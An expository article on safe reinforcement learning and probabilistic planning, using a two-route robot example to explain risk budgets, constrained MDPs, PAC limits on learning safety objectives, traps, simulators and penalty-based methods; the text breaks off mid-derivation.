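# Safe reinforcement learning and probabilistic planning: what must be assumed about an environment before safety can be guaranteed

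## Markov decision processes, learning, planning and what a safety guarantee says

Reinforcement learning and probabilistic planning are two families of methods for choosing actions in an environment that responds partly at random. Both describe the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. A reinforcement learner starts without these probabilities and learns by trial what its actions do, whereas a planner is given them and computes what to do before acting. Safe reinforcement learning tries to avoid outcomes such as collisions during the trials, or at least in the behaviour that results from them. How much safety it can guarantee depends on the assumptions made about the environment in advance.

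The subject joins two older lines of research. According to *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026), AI researchers mostly worked on maximising reward, while researchers in formal verification (the mathematical checking of systems against a specification) mostly worked on safety constraints. Probabilistic model checking, a verification technique, computes the probability that a system meets a stated requirement, but it requires a fully specified MDP. Reinforcement learning does not, but the learner tries harmful actions while it explores.

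### States, policies and unsafe states

The transition function $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. For each $s$ and $a$, these probabilities sum to one. "Markov" means that they depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. A reward function assigns a number $R(s,a,s')$ to each transition.

A policy is the rule by which the agent acts. The simplest kind assigns one action to each state, and a randomised policy assigns a distribution over actions. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let the policy depend on the whole history of states and actions, which becomes useful once an agent has to keep track of how much risk it has already run. The value of a policy $\pi$ from a start state $s_0$ is its expected total reward,

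$$V^\pi(s_0)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

For safety, a designer marks some states as unsafe. Call that set $U$. The quantity of interest is then

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi\big(s_t\in U \text{ for some } t\le h\big),$$

the probability that the agent enters an unsafe state within $h$ steps. The number $h$ is the horizon; dropping it gives the probability of ever entering one.

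A requirement may also involve order or deadlines, such as a drone having to reach its target within 30 minutes. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains that one can translate such a requirement into a small automaton, run it alongside the MDP, and mark the combined states in which the requirement has failed. This method works for any requirement whose violation shows up after finitely many steps. The requirement that the drone eventually arrives is not of that kind, because no finite delay proves that it never will.

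### A robot with two routes

A small example will do for most of what follows. A robot stands at a start state and has two actions. *Short* takes it over rough ground: with probability $1-p$ it arrives and earns 10, and with probability $p$ it falls, earns nothing and cannot get up again. *Long* goes round, earns 4 and never ends in a fall. The true value of $p$ is 0.02. The expected rewards are

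$$V(\textit{Short}) = 0.98\times 10 + 0.02\times 0 = 9.8, \qquad V(\textit{Long}) = 4.$$

The fallen state is a trap, meaning a state the robot cannot leave and from which no good outcome is possible. It is also the only unsafe state, so the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is 0.02 under *Short* and 0 under *Long*.

*Short* has a much higher expected reward than the other route. The two routes have equal expected reward when $10(1-p)=4$, or $p=0.6$, so a robot that maximised only expected reward would take the rough ground even if it fell on 59 trips out of 100.

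### Samples or probabilities

A planner is given the value 0.02 as an input. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes planning from learning on this basis, since a planner receives the full model of the environment and so has no uncertainty about its transitions or rewards. A learner must estimate $p$ from samples, which it can get in several ways. In *AI Planning*, Chen, Verma and colleagues (2024) order the kinds of access to an MDP from least to most, starting with an agent that "only lives once" and ending with one that has the complete transition function. The table adds a learner that has only a fixed dataset, a case that Brorholt and colleagues distinguish from their own.

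| Access | What the agent can do | The robot's case |
|---|---|---|
| Live system, no reset | Act once, from wherever it now stands | The first fall ends everything |
| Episodes with resets | Act, then start again from an initial state | Somebody puts a working robot back at the start after each trip |
| Log | Read recorded transitions and try nothing new | A log without *Short* trips holds no information about $p$ |
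| Simulator | Pick any state and action and draw a next state | A thousand simulated falls break nothing |
| Full probabilities | Look up $T(s,a,s')$ | The entry for a fall on *Short* is 0.02 |

Chen and colleagues add one more level above the last row, where the probabilities come in a compact symbolic form that a planner can use to plan faster. They also mention nondeterministic planning, where the planner has the possible outcomes of each action but not their probabilities. These outcomes form a transition graph, which for the robot shows only that *Short* can end in a fall and *Long* cannot.

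*A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2020) points out that the most informative access to an environment is typically the hardest to obtain. For a robot, writing down correct probabilities for every state and action is much harder than collecting samples by letting it walk. The paper also uses "model" broadly, for anything that an agent can query in any order, including a simulator. The narrower sense that matters for proving a safety bound is a description of the transition probabilities that one can compute with, not merely sample from.

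Simulators make the distinction between learning and planning slightly less sharp. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers a learner that has a simulator during training but must act without one afterwards. It notes that the same algorithms can be used for planning in large state spaces, with the model in place of the environment. A simulator reduces the harm that mistakes cause during training, but it does not show that the real environment matches the simulated one, for example in how slippery the ground is.

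In "model-based" reinforcement learning, the agent usually collects transitions, fits a model to them, and uses that model to work out its policy. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this for systems with continuous states. Their algorithm fits a statistical model to the data from earlier episodes, draws a finite set of possible dynamics from it, and looks for a policy that keeps within a cost limit under every one of them. Moerland and colleagues define model-based learning more broadly, to include some methods that start from a known model. For safety, the useful distinction is whether the probabilities came from data. If they did, the method is still learning, even though it plans with a model, and any guarantee has to account for errors in the data.

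The robot example shows how large those errors can be. Suppose the robot makes 30 *Short* trips, and somebody replaces it after any fall. The chance of seeing no falls is $0.98^{30}$, or about 55%. So more often than not, the observed frequency of falls is zero, and a planner that treats this as the true probability will compute that *Short* is perfectly safe. That calculation is correct for an environment where $p=0$, but in the robot's actual environment $p=0.02$.

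### What "safe" can mean

Safety guarantees in this field are worded similarly but mean different things. *Short* satisfies some of them and fails others, even for the same ground, robot and value of $p$.

The simplest requirement is that the robot never falls. *Short* fails it, and would still fail it at $p=0.0001$. In a finite MDP, we can check this requirement without knowing the probabilities, by checking whether any chain of possible transitions leads to a fall. Könighofer and colleagues call this an absolute guarantee and treat the environment as an opponent who may pick any possible outcome, however unlikely. This guarantee is often too strict, and they give the example of a drone that cannot be guaranteed to avoid other aircraft that fly erratically. The alternative is a risk budget, the largest probability of reaching an unsafe state that someone is willing to accept. Hamel-De le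 Court and colleagues maximise expected reward while keeping the probability of violation at or below a chosen threshold. *Short* is allowed and is the best choice with a budget of 0.05, but it is not allowed with a budget of 0.01.

With a budget of 0.01, the robot may toss a fair coin to choose between the two routes. Its overall probability of a fall is then $0.5\times0.02=0.01$, exactly on budget, and its expected reward is $0.5\times9.8+0.5\times4=6.9$, higher than for *Long* alone. This policy is formally safe, but it is questionable whether the coin protects anyone on the trips where it comes up *Short*, since those trips still carry the full 2% risk of a fall.

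Many algorithms limit an average cost instead of a probability. The usual framework is the constrained MDP, in which each step may incur a cost and the policy must keep the expected total below a limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven formulations of safety and count this one among the most popular, partly because expected cost has the same mathematical structure as expected reward. An inequality in their survey links it to the risk budget:

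$$\Pr(\text{at least one visit to an unsafe state}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\text{number of visits}].$$

A limit on the expected number of visits therefore also limits the probability of any visit. The converse is false, because the expected number can be much larger than the probability. If the robot's cost is 1 at the moment of falling and 0 otherwise, the expected cost of *Short* and its probability of a fall are both 0.02. If the cost is instead 1 for every step spent on the ground, with 50 steps left in the episode, the expected cost rises to $0.02\times50=1$. A limit of 0.05 on expected cost then rules out *Short*, even though a fall is no more likely than before.

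Discounting can reverse the comparison. With $\gamma=0.99$, a fall at step 100 adds only about 0.37 to the discounted count, so a limit on that count no longer bounds the probability directly. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) formulates both kinds of constraint and likewise concludes that, with a suitable choice of cost, a limit on expected cost can imply the limit on probability, but that the two are not equivalent. A limit on an average also guarantees little about any single run. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead requires the constraint to hold with probability one, including during training.

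Time matters as much as the threshold. A 2% risk per trip satisfies a budget of 0.05 for one trip. If the robot always takes *Short*, the chance of a fall passes one half over 35 trips and reaches about 87% over 100. If the trips never stop, a fall is certain, and the same is true of any risk that stays above some fixed positive level at each step. Könighofer and colleagues give this as the reason probabilistic guarantees often cover a finite number of steps, such as the length of a mission or the expected life of a battery.

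A robot also needs memory to make the best use of a risk budget that covers the whole mission. Suppose it makes two trips with a total budget of 2%. If it always does the same thing at the start state, it must go *Long* twice and earn 8, because going *Short* twice carries a risk of 3.96%. If it remembers which trip it is on, it can go *Long* first and *Short* second, earning an expected 13.8 at a risk of exactly 2%. The reverse order earns slightly less, 13.72, because a fall on the first trip prevents the second.

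A risk limit such as "at most 5%" is incomplete without the number of steps it covers, and that number can greatly change the result. Brorholt and colleagues tested this with a shield, a filter that uses a model to block or replace actions that carry too much risk. In one of their environments, "crossroads", the agent picks one of two roads at the start and follows it for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other gives more reward but carries a risk of entering an unsafe state at each step. The shield's target was a risk of at most 5% within its lookahead. With lookaheads from 6 to 75 steps, the final policies took the higher-reward road and had a 40.1% chance of an unsafe episode. With lookaheads of 100 steps or more, that chance fell to 0.0% and the average reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

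So far "safe" has described a finished policy, but a learner also runs risks while it is still choosing one. Say the robot settles on *Long* after 200 training trips on *Short*. It never falls under its final policy, but training carried a 98% chance of at least one fall, and an average of four falls if the robot was replaced after each one. A training-time guarantee covers those trips too. Vignola and colleagues require the policy used in every episode, including the first, to keep its expected cost under the limit, and they note that many algorithms for constrained MDPs ensure safety only once they have converged. Mestres and colleagues make a similar point about the popular constrained methods. Brorholt and colleagues count violations during training and separately compute the risk of the finished policy. They observe that caution in training can stop the learner from finding a better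 route, including a safer one. Even a training-time guarantee of this sort applies to one episode at a time, so a thousand episodes with a 2% risk each would still lead to about twenty falls.

Finally, a guarantee may be certain given its assumptions, or it may hold with a stated confidence. Suppose a log contains 100 *Short* trips and no fall. If $p$ were 0.03 or more, a log like this would occur less than 5% of the time, so an engineer can say with 95% confidence that $p$ is below 0.03. The 0.03 is a bound on the risk of a fall on the robot's next trip. Because the confidence is only 95%, the logged trips may have gone well by chance and the true risk may be higher, with no limit on how much higher. A guarantee with both a risk bound and a confidence level is called a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use separate parameters for the confidence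 that the learned description contains the true MDP and for the accepted probability of violation.

The safety result of Mestres and colleagues covers a sequence of policy updates, and the chance that it fails grows in proportion to the number of updates. If each update has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, the guarantee holds with 90% confidence after a thousand updates. It also allows the policy to exceed the limit by a small margin, which depends on the bias of the estimates and the number of trial runs used for each one. Safety throughout training, with high probability and up to a margin, is a real guarantee, but a good deal weaker than the word "safe" suggests.

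### The assumptions a guarantee can rest on

None of these promises comes free, because without some structural assumption about the dynamics nobody can certify any policy as safe, as Vignola and colleagues remark. The candidates, in the order in which the argument takes them up, look like this for the robot:

1. The environment is some MDP, which leaves $p$ free to be anything from 0 to 1.
2. The learner can observe falls, or a cost that stands for them, and can afford enough samples to estimate their average or their risk.
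3. Somebody knows the full model, so that $p=0.02$ and every other probability and reward are inputs to a calculation.
4. Somebody knows the safety-relevant dynamics, here the chance of a fall on each route, while the rewards may remain unknown.
5. Somebody knows the transition graph, and perhaps a minimum probability for every transition that can happen at all, but not the probabilities themselves.
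6. Similar situations behave alike, so that trips over one stretch of rough ground tell the robot something about the next.
7. Somebody already has a baseline policy that is safe, such as always taking *Long*.

Even with a full model, the strongest of these assumptions, a safety guarantee holds for a real robot only if the model is correct and the robot can tell which state it is in.

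## Why assuming only a Markov decision process is not enough

Assuming only that an environment is an MDP barely constrains it, because an action may lead to any next states with any probabilities. A learner that must be safe in every MDP therefore cannot guarantee that even its first action is safe.

### The first action

Suppose an agent starts in a state with $k$ actions. Exactly one is safe, the other $k-1$ lead straight to an unsafe state, and nothing tells the agent which is which. The agent may choose in any way it likes, including at random. Let $q_i$ be the probability that it takes action $i$ first. These probabilities sum to 1, so at least one of them, say $q_j$, is no larger than $1/k$. In the environment where $j$ is the safe action,

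$$\Pr(\text{failure at the first step}) = 1-q_j \;\ge\; 1-\frac1k .$$

This means a failure probability of at least 50% with two actions and at least 90% with ten. A more sophisticated agent can't do better, because nothing it observes before its first action depends on which environment it is in. Its best option is to pick an action uniformly at random, which fails with probability exactly $1-1/k$ in each of the $k$ environments.

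The average case is as bad as the worst case. If all $k$ environments are equally likely, every agent fails with probability $1-1/k$ on average, whatever its $q_i$. An agent can do better only if several actions are safe or if the safe one is easier to guess. That may well be true of most places a robot goes, but it is a further assumption about the environment. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, also conclude that without some prior knowledge, such as a set of safe actions or part of the dynamics, nobody can guarantee safety for the first step of learning or for the steps after it.

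The later steps are no easier. Suppose the agent must pass through $n$ states, each with its own hidden safe action among $k$ actions, and surviving some states gives it no information about the others. Then some assignment of safe actions leaves the agent at most a $k^{-n}$ chance of survival, which is below 0.1% for two actions and ten states. Resets help because the agent can find the safe action in a state by elimination. But for any agent there is an environment in which it fails at least $(k-1)/2$ times on average before finding that action, and these failures all count against a guarantee that covers training.

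If the agent also has a "do nothing" action that it knows is harmless, it can stay safe by standing still. Let $q$ be the probability that it ever tries anything else. As long as it does nothing, it sees the same thing in every environment, so $q$ is the same in all of them. In the environment where every other action is fatal, the agent fails with probability $q$. An agent that must keep its probability of failure to at most 5% in every environment therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever trying another action, even where all its actions are harmless. If the limit is zero, it stands still forever and learns nothing.

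An agent with a larger safe region still faces the same problem at the region's border. Roderick and colleagues give their agent a set of state-action pairs that it can explore safely and learn fully. To leave that set safely, the agent must use what it has seen inside to predict what would happen outside, so they also give it a measure of similarity between state-action pairs. The MDP assumption alone doesn't support such predictions, because the probabilities for one state-action pair place no limit on those for another.

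### What it costs to show that a risk is small

Suppose the engineers accept a fall probability of up to 5% per trip on *Short* and want to be 95% confident that the true $p$ is within that limit. They plan a number of trips, $n$, and will approve the route if none ends in a fall. If $p$ were exactly 0.05, the chance of $n$ clean trips would be $0.95^n$. They need this to be at most 0.05, so

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} \approx 58.4,$$

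which means 59 trips.

The true $p$ is 0.02, so the route is well within the limit. But the chance of at least one fall in 59 trips is $1-0.98^{59}$, or about 70%, so the test will probably break the robot and fail to show that the route is acceptably safe. The engineers could plan a longer test that allows one fall, but it would take 93 trips and a replacement robot. *Short* would pass it only about 44% of the time, with nearly two falls on average.

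A stricter limit does not make the test safer. To show that $p$ is at most 1%, the engineers need 299 clean trips. If the true risk is again two fifths of the limit, now 0.4%, the chance of a fall during the test is again about 70%, because the number of trips rises as fast as the risk per trip falls. The 59-trip test has at most a 5% chance of a fall only if the true $p$ is below about 0.09%, nearly sixty times smaller than the limit the test is meant to establish.

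Without resets, a robot that cannot get up after a fall also has trouble estimating its probability $p$ of falling. While it is still walking, its record contains no falls, whether $p=0.02$ or $p=0.5$, so it can learn about $p$ only from the length of the record. It cannot make the usual estimate, falls divided by trips, until it falls, and by then it can no longer use the estimate.

Testing can still be worthwhile despite these numbers. If the engineers own a hundred cheap robots and a soft mat, they can reasonably run 59 trips to get a good bound. But the MDP assumption alone gives them no way to get that bound without running trips that might fail.

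### Leaks too slow to see

So far each trip has ended after a few steps. Suppose instead that the robot must stand somewhere indefinitely, and that it tips over with probability $e$ at each step. The chance that it is still upright after $h$ steps is $(1-e)^h$. This stays at 1 if $e$ is zero and otherwise shrinks towards zero as $h$ grows, as it does for a robot that keeps taking *Short* forever.

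Suppose $e$ is one in a million. The robot has about a 37% chance of lasting a million steps and a 5% chance of lasting three million. An engineer who watches it for 10,000 steps has a 99% chance of seeing no disaster, the same result as if $e$ were zero. Watching longer would not rule out a smaller leak, because whatever number of steps $N$ the engineer chooses, a leak of $0.01/N$ or less will stay hidden for all $N$ steps with probability at least 99%. Any rule that declares a place safe forever after $N$ steps without a disaster will therefore be wrong, almost every time, for some places where disaster is certain.

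A deadline removes this difficulty because it limits the error from mistaking a small leak for zero. If the leak has probability $e$ per step, ignoring it over $h$ steps understates the risk by at most $e\times h$. For a leak of one in a million over 1,000 steps, that is at most 0.1 percentage points. With an infinite horizon, the same mistake can lead an engineer to estimate the risk as 0 when it is actually 1.

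### Which requirements a learner can learn to meet

In 2021, two groups working at the same time stated and proved this formally. Both considered requirements written in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually", "next" and "until". The learner knows the requirement but not the transition probabilities. It must, with probability at least $1-\delta$, find a policy whose probability of meeting the requirement is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

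Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, call an LTL formula PAC-learnable if some algorithm can find, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a policy whose probability of satisfying the formula is within $\varepsilon$ of optimal. The algorithm must do this in every finite MDP and for every $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, using a number of samples polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$ and the numbers of states and actions. The number of samples may depend on the formula, but not on the transition probabilities. They prove that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, which means that for some fixed $H$, the first $H$ steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies the formula. "Avoid unsafe states for 100 steps" is finitary, but "always avoid unsafe states" and "eventually reach the goal" are not.

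Their counterexample is a pair of small MDPs. The agent waits in a state $g$ with two actions. In one MDP the left-hand action, say, leads to a good state with probability $p$ and the other leads to a bad state with probability $p$; otherwise the agent stays in $g$. In the other MDP the two actions swap roles. An agent that always takes the right action never reaches the bad state, and an agent that always takes the wrong one eventually reaches it with certainty. Until the agent sees itself leave $g$, it cannot tell the two MDPs apart and can only guess. From this Yang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the number of samples,

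$$N \;\ge\; \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)} .$$

For $\delta=0.05$, the bound is 114 samples when $p=0.02$ and about 2.3 million when $p$ is one in a million. It goes to infinity as $p$ goes to zero, so no number of samples chosen in advance is enough for a learner that does not know $p$.

They also ran existing LTL learning algorithms on the pair, with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy kept rising as $p$ fell. The algorithms do learn, but someone watching the training run cannot know how long learning will take.

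Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of safety specifications, those of the form "always stay in safe states". Their result rules out any sample bound that depends only on the numbers of states and actions, the size of the specification and the two error parameters, however fast the bound grows.

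The proof uses an environment with two states, in which the agent can stay where it is or move to the other state and stay there. One state leads to disaster with a tiny probability at each step and the other never does, but the agent does not know which is which. No policy can be near-optimal in both versions of this environment, because a policy that almost always stays in the safe state in one version almost always ends in disaster in the other. Suppose an algorithm guaranteed, with 90% confidence, that it would output a bad policy at most $N$ times. The probability of disaster can be made so small that, in 90% of runs, none occurs during the algorithm's first $2N+1$ outputs. In both versions, at least 80% of runs then have no disaster in that time and at most $N$ bad policies. Until a disaster occurs, the algorithm's experience is the same in both versions, so most of these outputs would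 have to be good for one version in at least 80% of cases and good for the other in at least 80% of cases. These cases cannot overlap, because at least one policy would then be good for both versions. Their probabilities would therefore add up to more than 100%, which is impossible, so no algorithm can give this guarantee.

Alur and colleagues trace the impossibility to a discontinuity. They describe an MDP in which any change to two probabilities, however small, changes the best policy for staying safe forever. The policy that is best after the change has no chance of staying safe forever in the original MDP. With an ordinary sum of discounted rewards, by contrast, small errors in the probabilities lead to only small losses in value. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) gives in its title a more general condition under which objectives can be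 learned.

Discounting makes the problem learnable, but it also changes the objective. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a cost of 1 for tipping over, the expected discounted cost of standing in the place with a leak of one in a million is about 0.0001. In the place that never leaks, the cost is 0. A learner that is accurate to within 0.01 meets its guarantee in either place, although the robot is certain to tip over eventually in the leaky one. Choosing a different discount factor does not solve this problem in general. Alur and colleagues prove that no translation a learner can carry out one step at a time, without knowing the probabilities, turns "always stay safe" into a discounted reward whose nearly best policies are always nearly best for safety.

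One can also keep the infinite horizon and assume more about the environment. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, add a parameter called the $\varepsilon$-recurrence time, $T$. Under a fixed policy, every run of a finite MDP eventually enters a group of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. $T$ is the smallest number of steps within which a run has, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, visited every state of such a group twice. The value for the whole MDP is the largest $T$ over all policies that choose one fixed action per state. The first $T$ steps of a run therefore nearly always show how it will behave forever.

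Given $T$, the algorithm returns a policy within $6\varepsilon$ of the best with probability at least $1-\delta$. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the number of steps on which it follows a policy more than $9\varepsilon$ from the best is at most polynomial in $T$ and the usual quantities. In the standing robot example, if the place leaks with probability $e$ per step, the fallen states are the only group that the robot cannot leave, and for $\varepsilon=0.05$ it takes about $3/e$ steps to reach them with 95% probability. An engineer who tells the algorithm that $T$ is at most 1,000 therefore rules out every leak between zero and roughly 0.3% per step. These are the leaks that the algorithm could not have found, so the engineer must know from another source that they do not exist. A known minimum transition probability would also give a bound on $T$.

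The algorithm also shows that such a guarantee has little to do with safety during learning. It treats any action it has tried too few times as if it led to success, which draws the agent towards whatever it knows least about. One of the paper's examples is a small grid with a trap, with 12 states, 4 actions and a recurrence time of 19. With the error parameters used there, the theorem's formula requires about 71 million tries of an action in a state before the algorithm counts that pair as known. Perez and colleagues saw no run end in a suboptimal policy and suggest that far fewer tries would be enough. But even a thousand tries of an action that may lead into a trap are possible only if falling into it does no harm.

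Despite these theorems, existing algorithms for LTL objectives work well in experiments, as Alur and colleagues point out. They suggest that realistic MDPs may have additional structure that makes learning possible. That seems right, and it is consistent with the theorems, which concern only what a learner can guarantee without assuming such structure. Yang and colleagues also mention a weaker option, an algorithm that reports whatever accuracy it has reached when its time runs out. The reported error can be as large as 1, which makes the report uninformative.

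Even for finitary requirements, "learnable" may still mean far too many samples. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a lower bound for finding a near-best policy in a given class $\Pi$, with $A$ actions, $X$ states and horizon $H$. In the worst case the number of samples is at least of the order of

$$\frac{\min\{A^H,\;|\Pi|,\;X\!A\}}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With a billion states, ten actions, 20 steps and a large enough class of policies, the numerator is ten billion. The bound would be much smaller if the learner could assume that many of those states behave alike.

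### How learning theory sets traps aside

The many strong theorems about how fast a reinforcement learning agent learns do not contradict this, because their assumptions or definitions exclude traps.

One family of theorems bounds regret, the difference between the reward the best policy would have collected and the reward the agent collected. A useful bound grows more slowly than time, so that the average loss per step goes to zero. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors and can never come back out. It earns 1 at every step behind one door and nothing behind the other. By the first-step argument with $k=2$, for some arrangement of the doors, the agent picks the wrong one with probability at least one half. Its expected regret after $t$ steps is at least $t/2$, so its expected average loss per step stays at least $1/2$. If the agent could walk back out, it would lose only the reward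 it missed before reaching the other door.

In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) observe that almost all exploration methods assume ergodicity, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other, so the agent can always get back to a state it has left. They write that this assumption rarely holds in interesting practical problems, although researchers present it as a harmless technical condition, and that the efficiency guarantees fail when it doesn't hold. Their example is a robot helicopter learning to fly, which cannot recover on its own after a crash.

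Moldovan and Abbeel replace the assumption with a restriction on the agent, which may follow only policies that leave it able to return to its home state with a chosen probability. To apply this restriction, the agent must start with a probability distribution over the possible dynamics, which is itself an assumption about the environment. For the agent to explore safely, the distribution usually has to link the dynamics of different states, so that the agent can learn about a state before going there.

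PAC-MDP theory deals with traps differently. It places the learner in a single unbroken run with no resets, as in the problem definition of *Incremental Model-based Learners With Formal Learning-Time Guarantees* (2012), and allows any MDP, including one with traps. The guarantee limits the number of mistakes. *Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) restates the definition, which Kakade introduced in 2003: a mistake is any time step $t$ at which

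$$V^{\mathcal A_t}(s_t) \;<\; V^*(s_t)-\varepsilon ,$$

where $V^{\mathcal A_t}$ is the value of what the algorithm does from time $t$ on and $V^*$ is the best possible value. Both are measured from $s_t$, the state the agent is in at that moment.

Once an agent is in a trap, no policy can do better than the one it is following, so every later step counts as optimal. An agent that takes a fatal action on its first step therefore makes at most one mistake under the PAC-MDP definition. An agent that stands still for 1,000 steps because it does not know which action is safe makes a mistake at nearly every step if a good action was available. By this measure, the agent that died learned faster than the cautious one. The PAC-MDP guarantee is still useful for describing how well an agent does from the state it has reached, but it does not limit the chance of ending up in a trap. Yang and colleagues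 and Alur and colleagues address this by judging every policy from the initial state and letting the learner reset.

Adding a safety requirement can also leave an agent stuck. An appendix to *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* describes "safe islands", regions that an agent can enter without danger but may be unable to leave. If no safe way out exists, the agent can stay there forever and still count as near-optimal. If a safe way out exists but the agent cannot establish this from inside, it may stay forever and make a mistake at every step. Roderick and colleagues avoid both cases by comparing their agent only with policies that keep to places from which it can safely return.

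### Whether a simulator removes the problem

The agent can make its mistakes in a simulator, where they do no harm. If one of $k$ actions is safe, the agent finds it after at most $k-1$ simulated failures, and 59 simulated trips on *Short* take a few seconds of computing time. If the simulator has the same transition probabilities as the real environment, the agent can learn what it needs to know before its first real action. This fully answers the first-step argument for a risk budget over a fixed number of steps, provided the number of states is manageable.

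Access to a simulator does not help with an unlimited horizon. The theorem of Yang and colleagues covers a learner that can pick any state and action and sample any number of next states, and Alur and colleagues give their learner a simulator that it can reset at any time. The slow leak is as hard to detect in a simulator as in the real environment. A billion simulated steps will miss a leak with a one-in-a-trillion chance per step 99.9% of the time. The lower bound for large state spaces also holds with this kind of access.

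The reply also assumes that the environment is, at least approximately, the particular MDP somebody has programmed. This is much stronger than assuming that it is some MDP. An approximate match is enough over a limited horizon. If the simulated chance of tipping over is wrong by at most 0.0001 per step, the risk of a fixed policy over 100 steps is wrong by at most one percentage point. But someone has to know the error is that small. An engineer who wants to check from experience alone whether the real fall probability on *Short* is below 5% needs the same 59 real trips as before, with the same 70% chance of a fall during them.

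If engineers can read a simulator's code and the probabilities are written there, they can look up whether a leak is exactly zero instead of waiting for one to appear in samples. A planner can also compute the risk of a policy over any horizon. The engineers are then relying on a known model rather than on trial and error.

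## Learning safety from samples: penalties, constraints and learned risk estimates

Many safe reinforcement learning methods work without a known model of the environment. The learner receives a signal whenever something unsafe happens and uses it to estimate how often its behaviour causes this. Designers use the signal to lower the reward, to limit the average rate of unsafe events, or to train a risk estimate used to block dangerous actions. These methods can prevent many accidents, but the learner has to collect the signal itself, so it has no protection at the start of training.

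### A penalty for falling

The simplest method subtracts a penalty $c$ from the robot's reward whenever it falls. The value of *Short* becomes

$$V(\textit{Short}) = 10(1-p) - c\,p ,$$

which equals the 4 that *Long* earns when $c = 6/p - 10$. For the true $p$ of 0.02, the choice flips at a penalty of 290. Below that the robot takes *Short*, and above it *Long*. If $p$ were 0.05 the flip would come at 110, and if $p$ were 0.005 it would come at 1,190.

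With a risk budget of 0.01, the best policy is the coin toss between the two routes, and no fixed penalty reliably produces it. With a penalty of 280, the robot always takes *Short*, at twice the permitted risk. With 300, it always takes *Long* and earns 2.9 less expected reward than the coin toss would. At exactly 290 the routes tie, so the coin toss is optimal, but so is always taking *Short*. An engineer would also need $p$ to calculate the 290, and the robot has not yet learned $p$.

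A cruder goal avoids this problem. If the robot should take *Short* whenever its risk is at most 5%, and *Long* otherwise, a penalty of 110 works for every $p$. But it works only because *Long* earns 4. If *Long* earned 9, the same penalty would make the robot refuse *Short* at any risk above about 0.8%. The risk a robot accepts under a given penalty therefore depends on the rest of the environment.

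Large penalties on rare events also slow learning. With a penalty of 300, *Short* is worth 3.8, only 0.2 less than *Long*. A single *Short* trip returns either 10 or −300, with a standard deviation of about 43. The robot would need about 47,000 trips to reduce the standard error of its average return to 0.2, and it would fall on about 940 of them.

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, tuned such a penalty on two maps of a simulated city. The agent earned 1 for reaching a goal and had to avoid cells with pedestrians and, on the larger map, a military zone. They tried six penalties from 0.1 to 1, training for 500,000 steps each time. On the larger map, the agent solved the task without a penalty. With any of the six penalties, its return was zero at the end of training, and it still committed about 140 violations. A likely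 reason for the zero return is that the agent incurred the penalty many times before it first reached the distant goal. On the smaller map, the agent learned the task, but raising the penalty from 0.1 to 1 only reduced violations from 112 to 99.

### A limit with an adjustable price

In a constrained MDP, the designer states the limit directly, as a bound $d$ on the policy's expected cost $C^\pi$. With a known model, a planner can solve this by linear programming. Without one, the usual approach is to turn the limit back into a penalty and adjust its size during training:

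$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_\pi\; V^\pi-\lambda\,(C^\pi-d).$$

The number $\lambda$ is called a Lagrange multiplier and plays the role of the penalty $c$. After each batch of experience with measured cost $\hat C$, the algorithm updates it by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\;\lambda+\eta(\hat C-d)\},$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. If the cost was over the limit the penalty rises, and if it was under the limit the penalty falls.

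Suppose each fall has a cost of 1, the limit is 0.01, the step size $\eta$ is 10, and the multiplier $\lambda$ starts at 0 and changes after every trip. Suppose also, generously, that the robot always knows which route is better at the current $\lambda$. It starts on *Short*, and each trip raises $\lambda$ by 0.1 on average. Reaching 290, where the robot switches to *Long*, therefore takes about 2,900 trips, with about 58 falls, twice as many as the limit allows. On *Long*, $\lambda$ drops by 0.1 per trip until *Short* looks better again, and the cycle repeats. In the long run the robot takes each route about half the time. A larger step size shortens the first phase but makes $\lambda$ fluctuate more. With $\eta=1{,}000$, the first fall raises $\lambda$ from 0 to 990, and the robot then takes *Long* for the next 70 trips.

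The update rule also limits the total number of excess falls. Each update leaves $\lambda$ at least as large as $\lambda+\eta(c_k-d)$, where $c_k$ is the cost of trip $k$. Adding these up over $K$ trips gives

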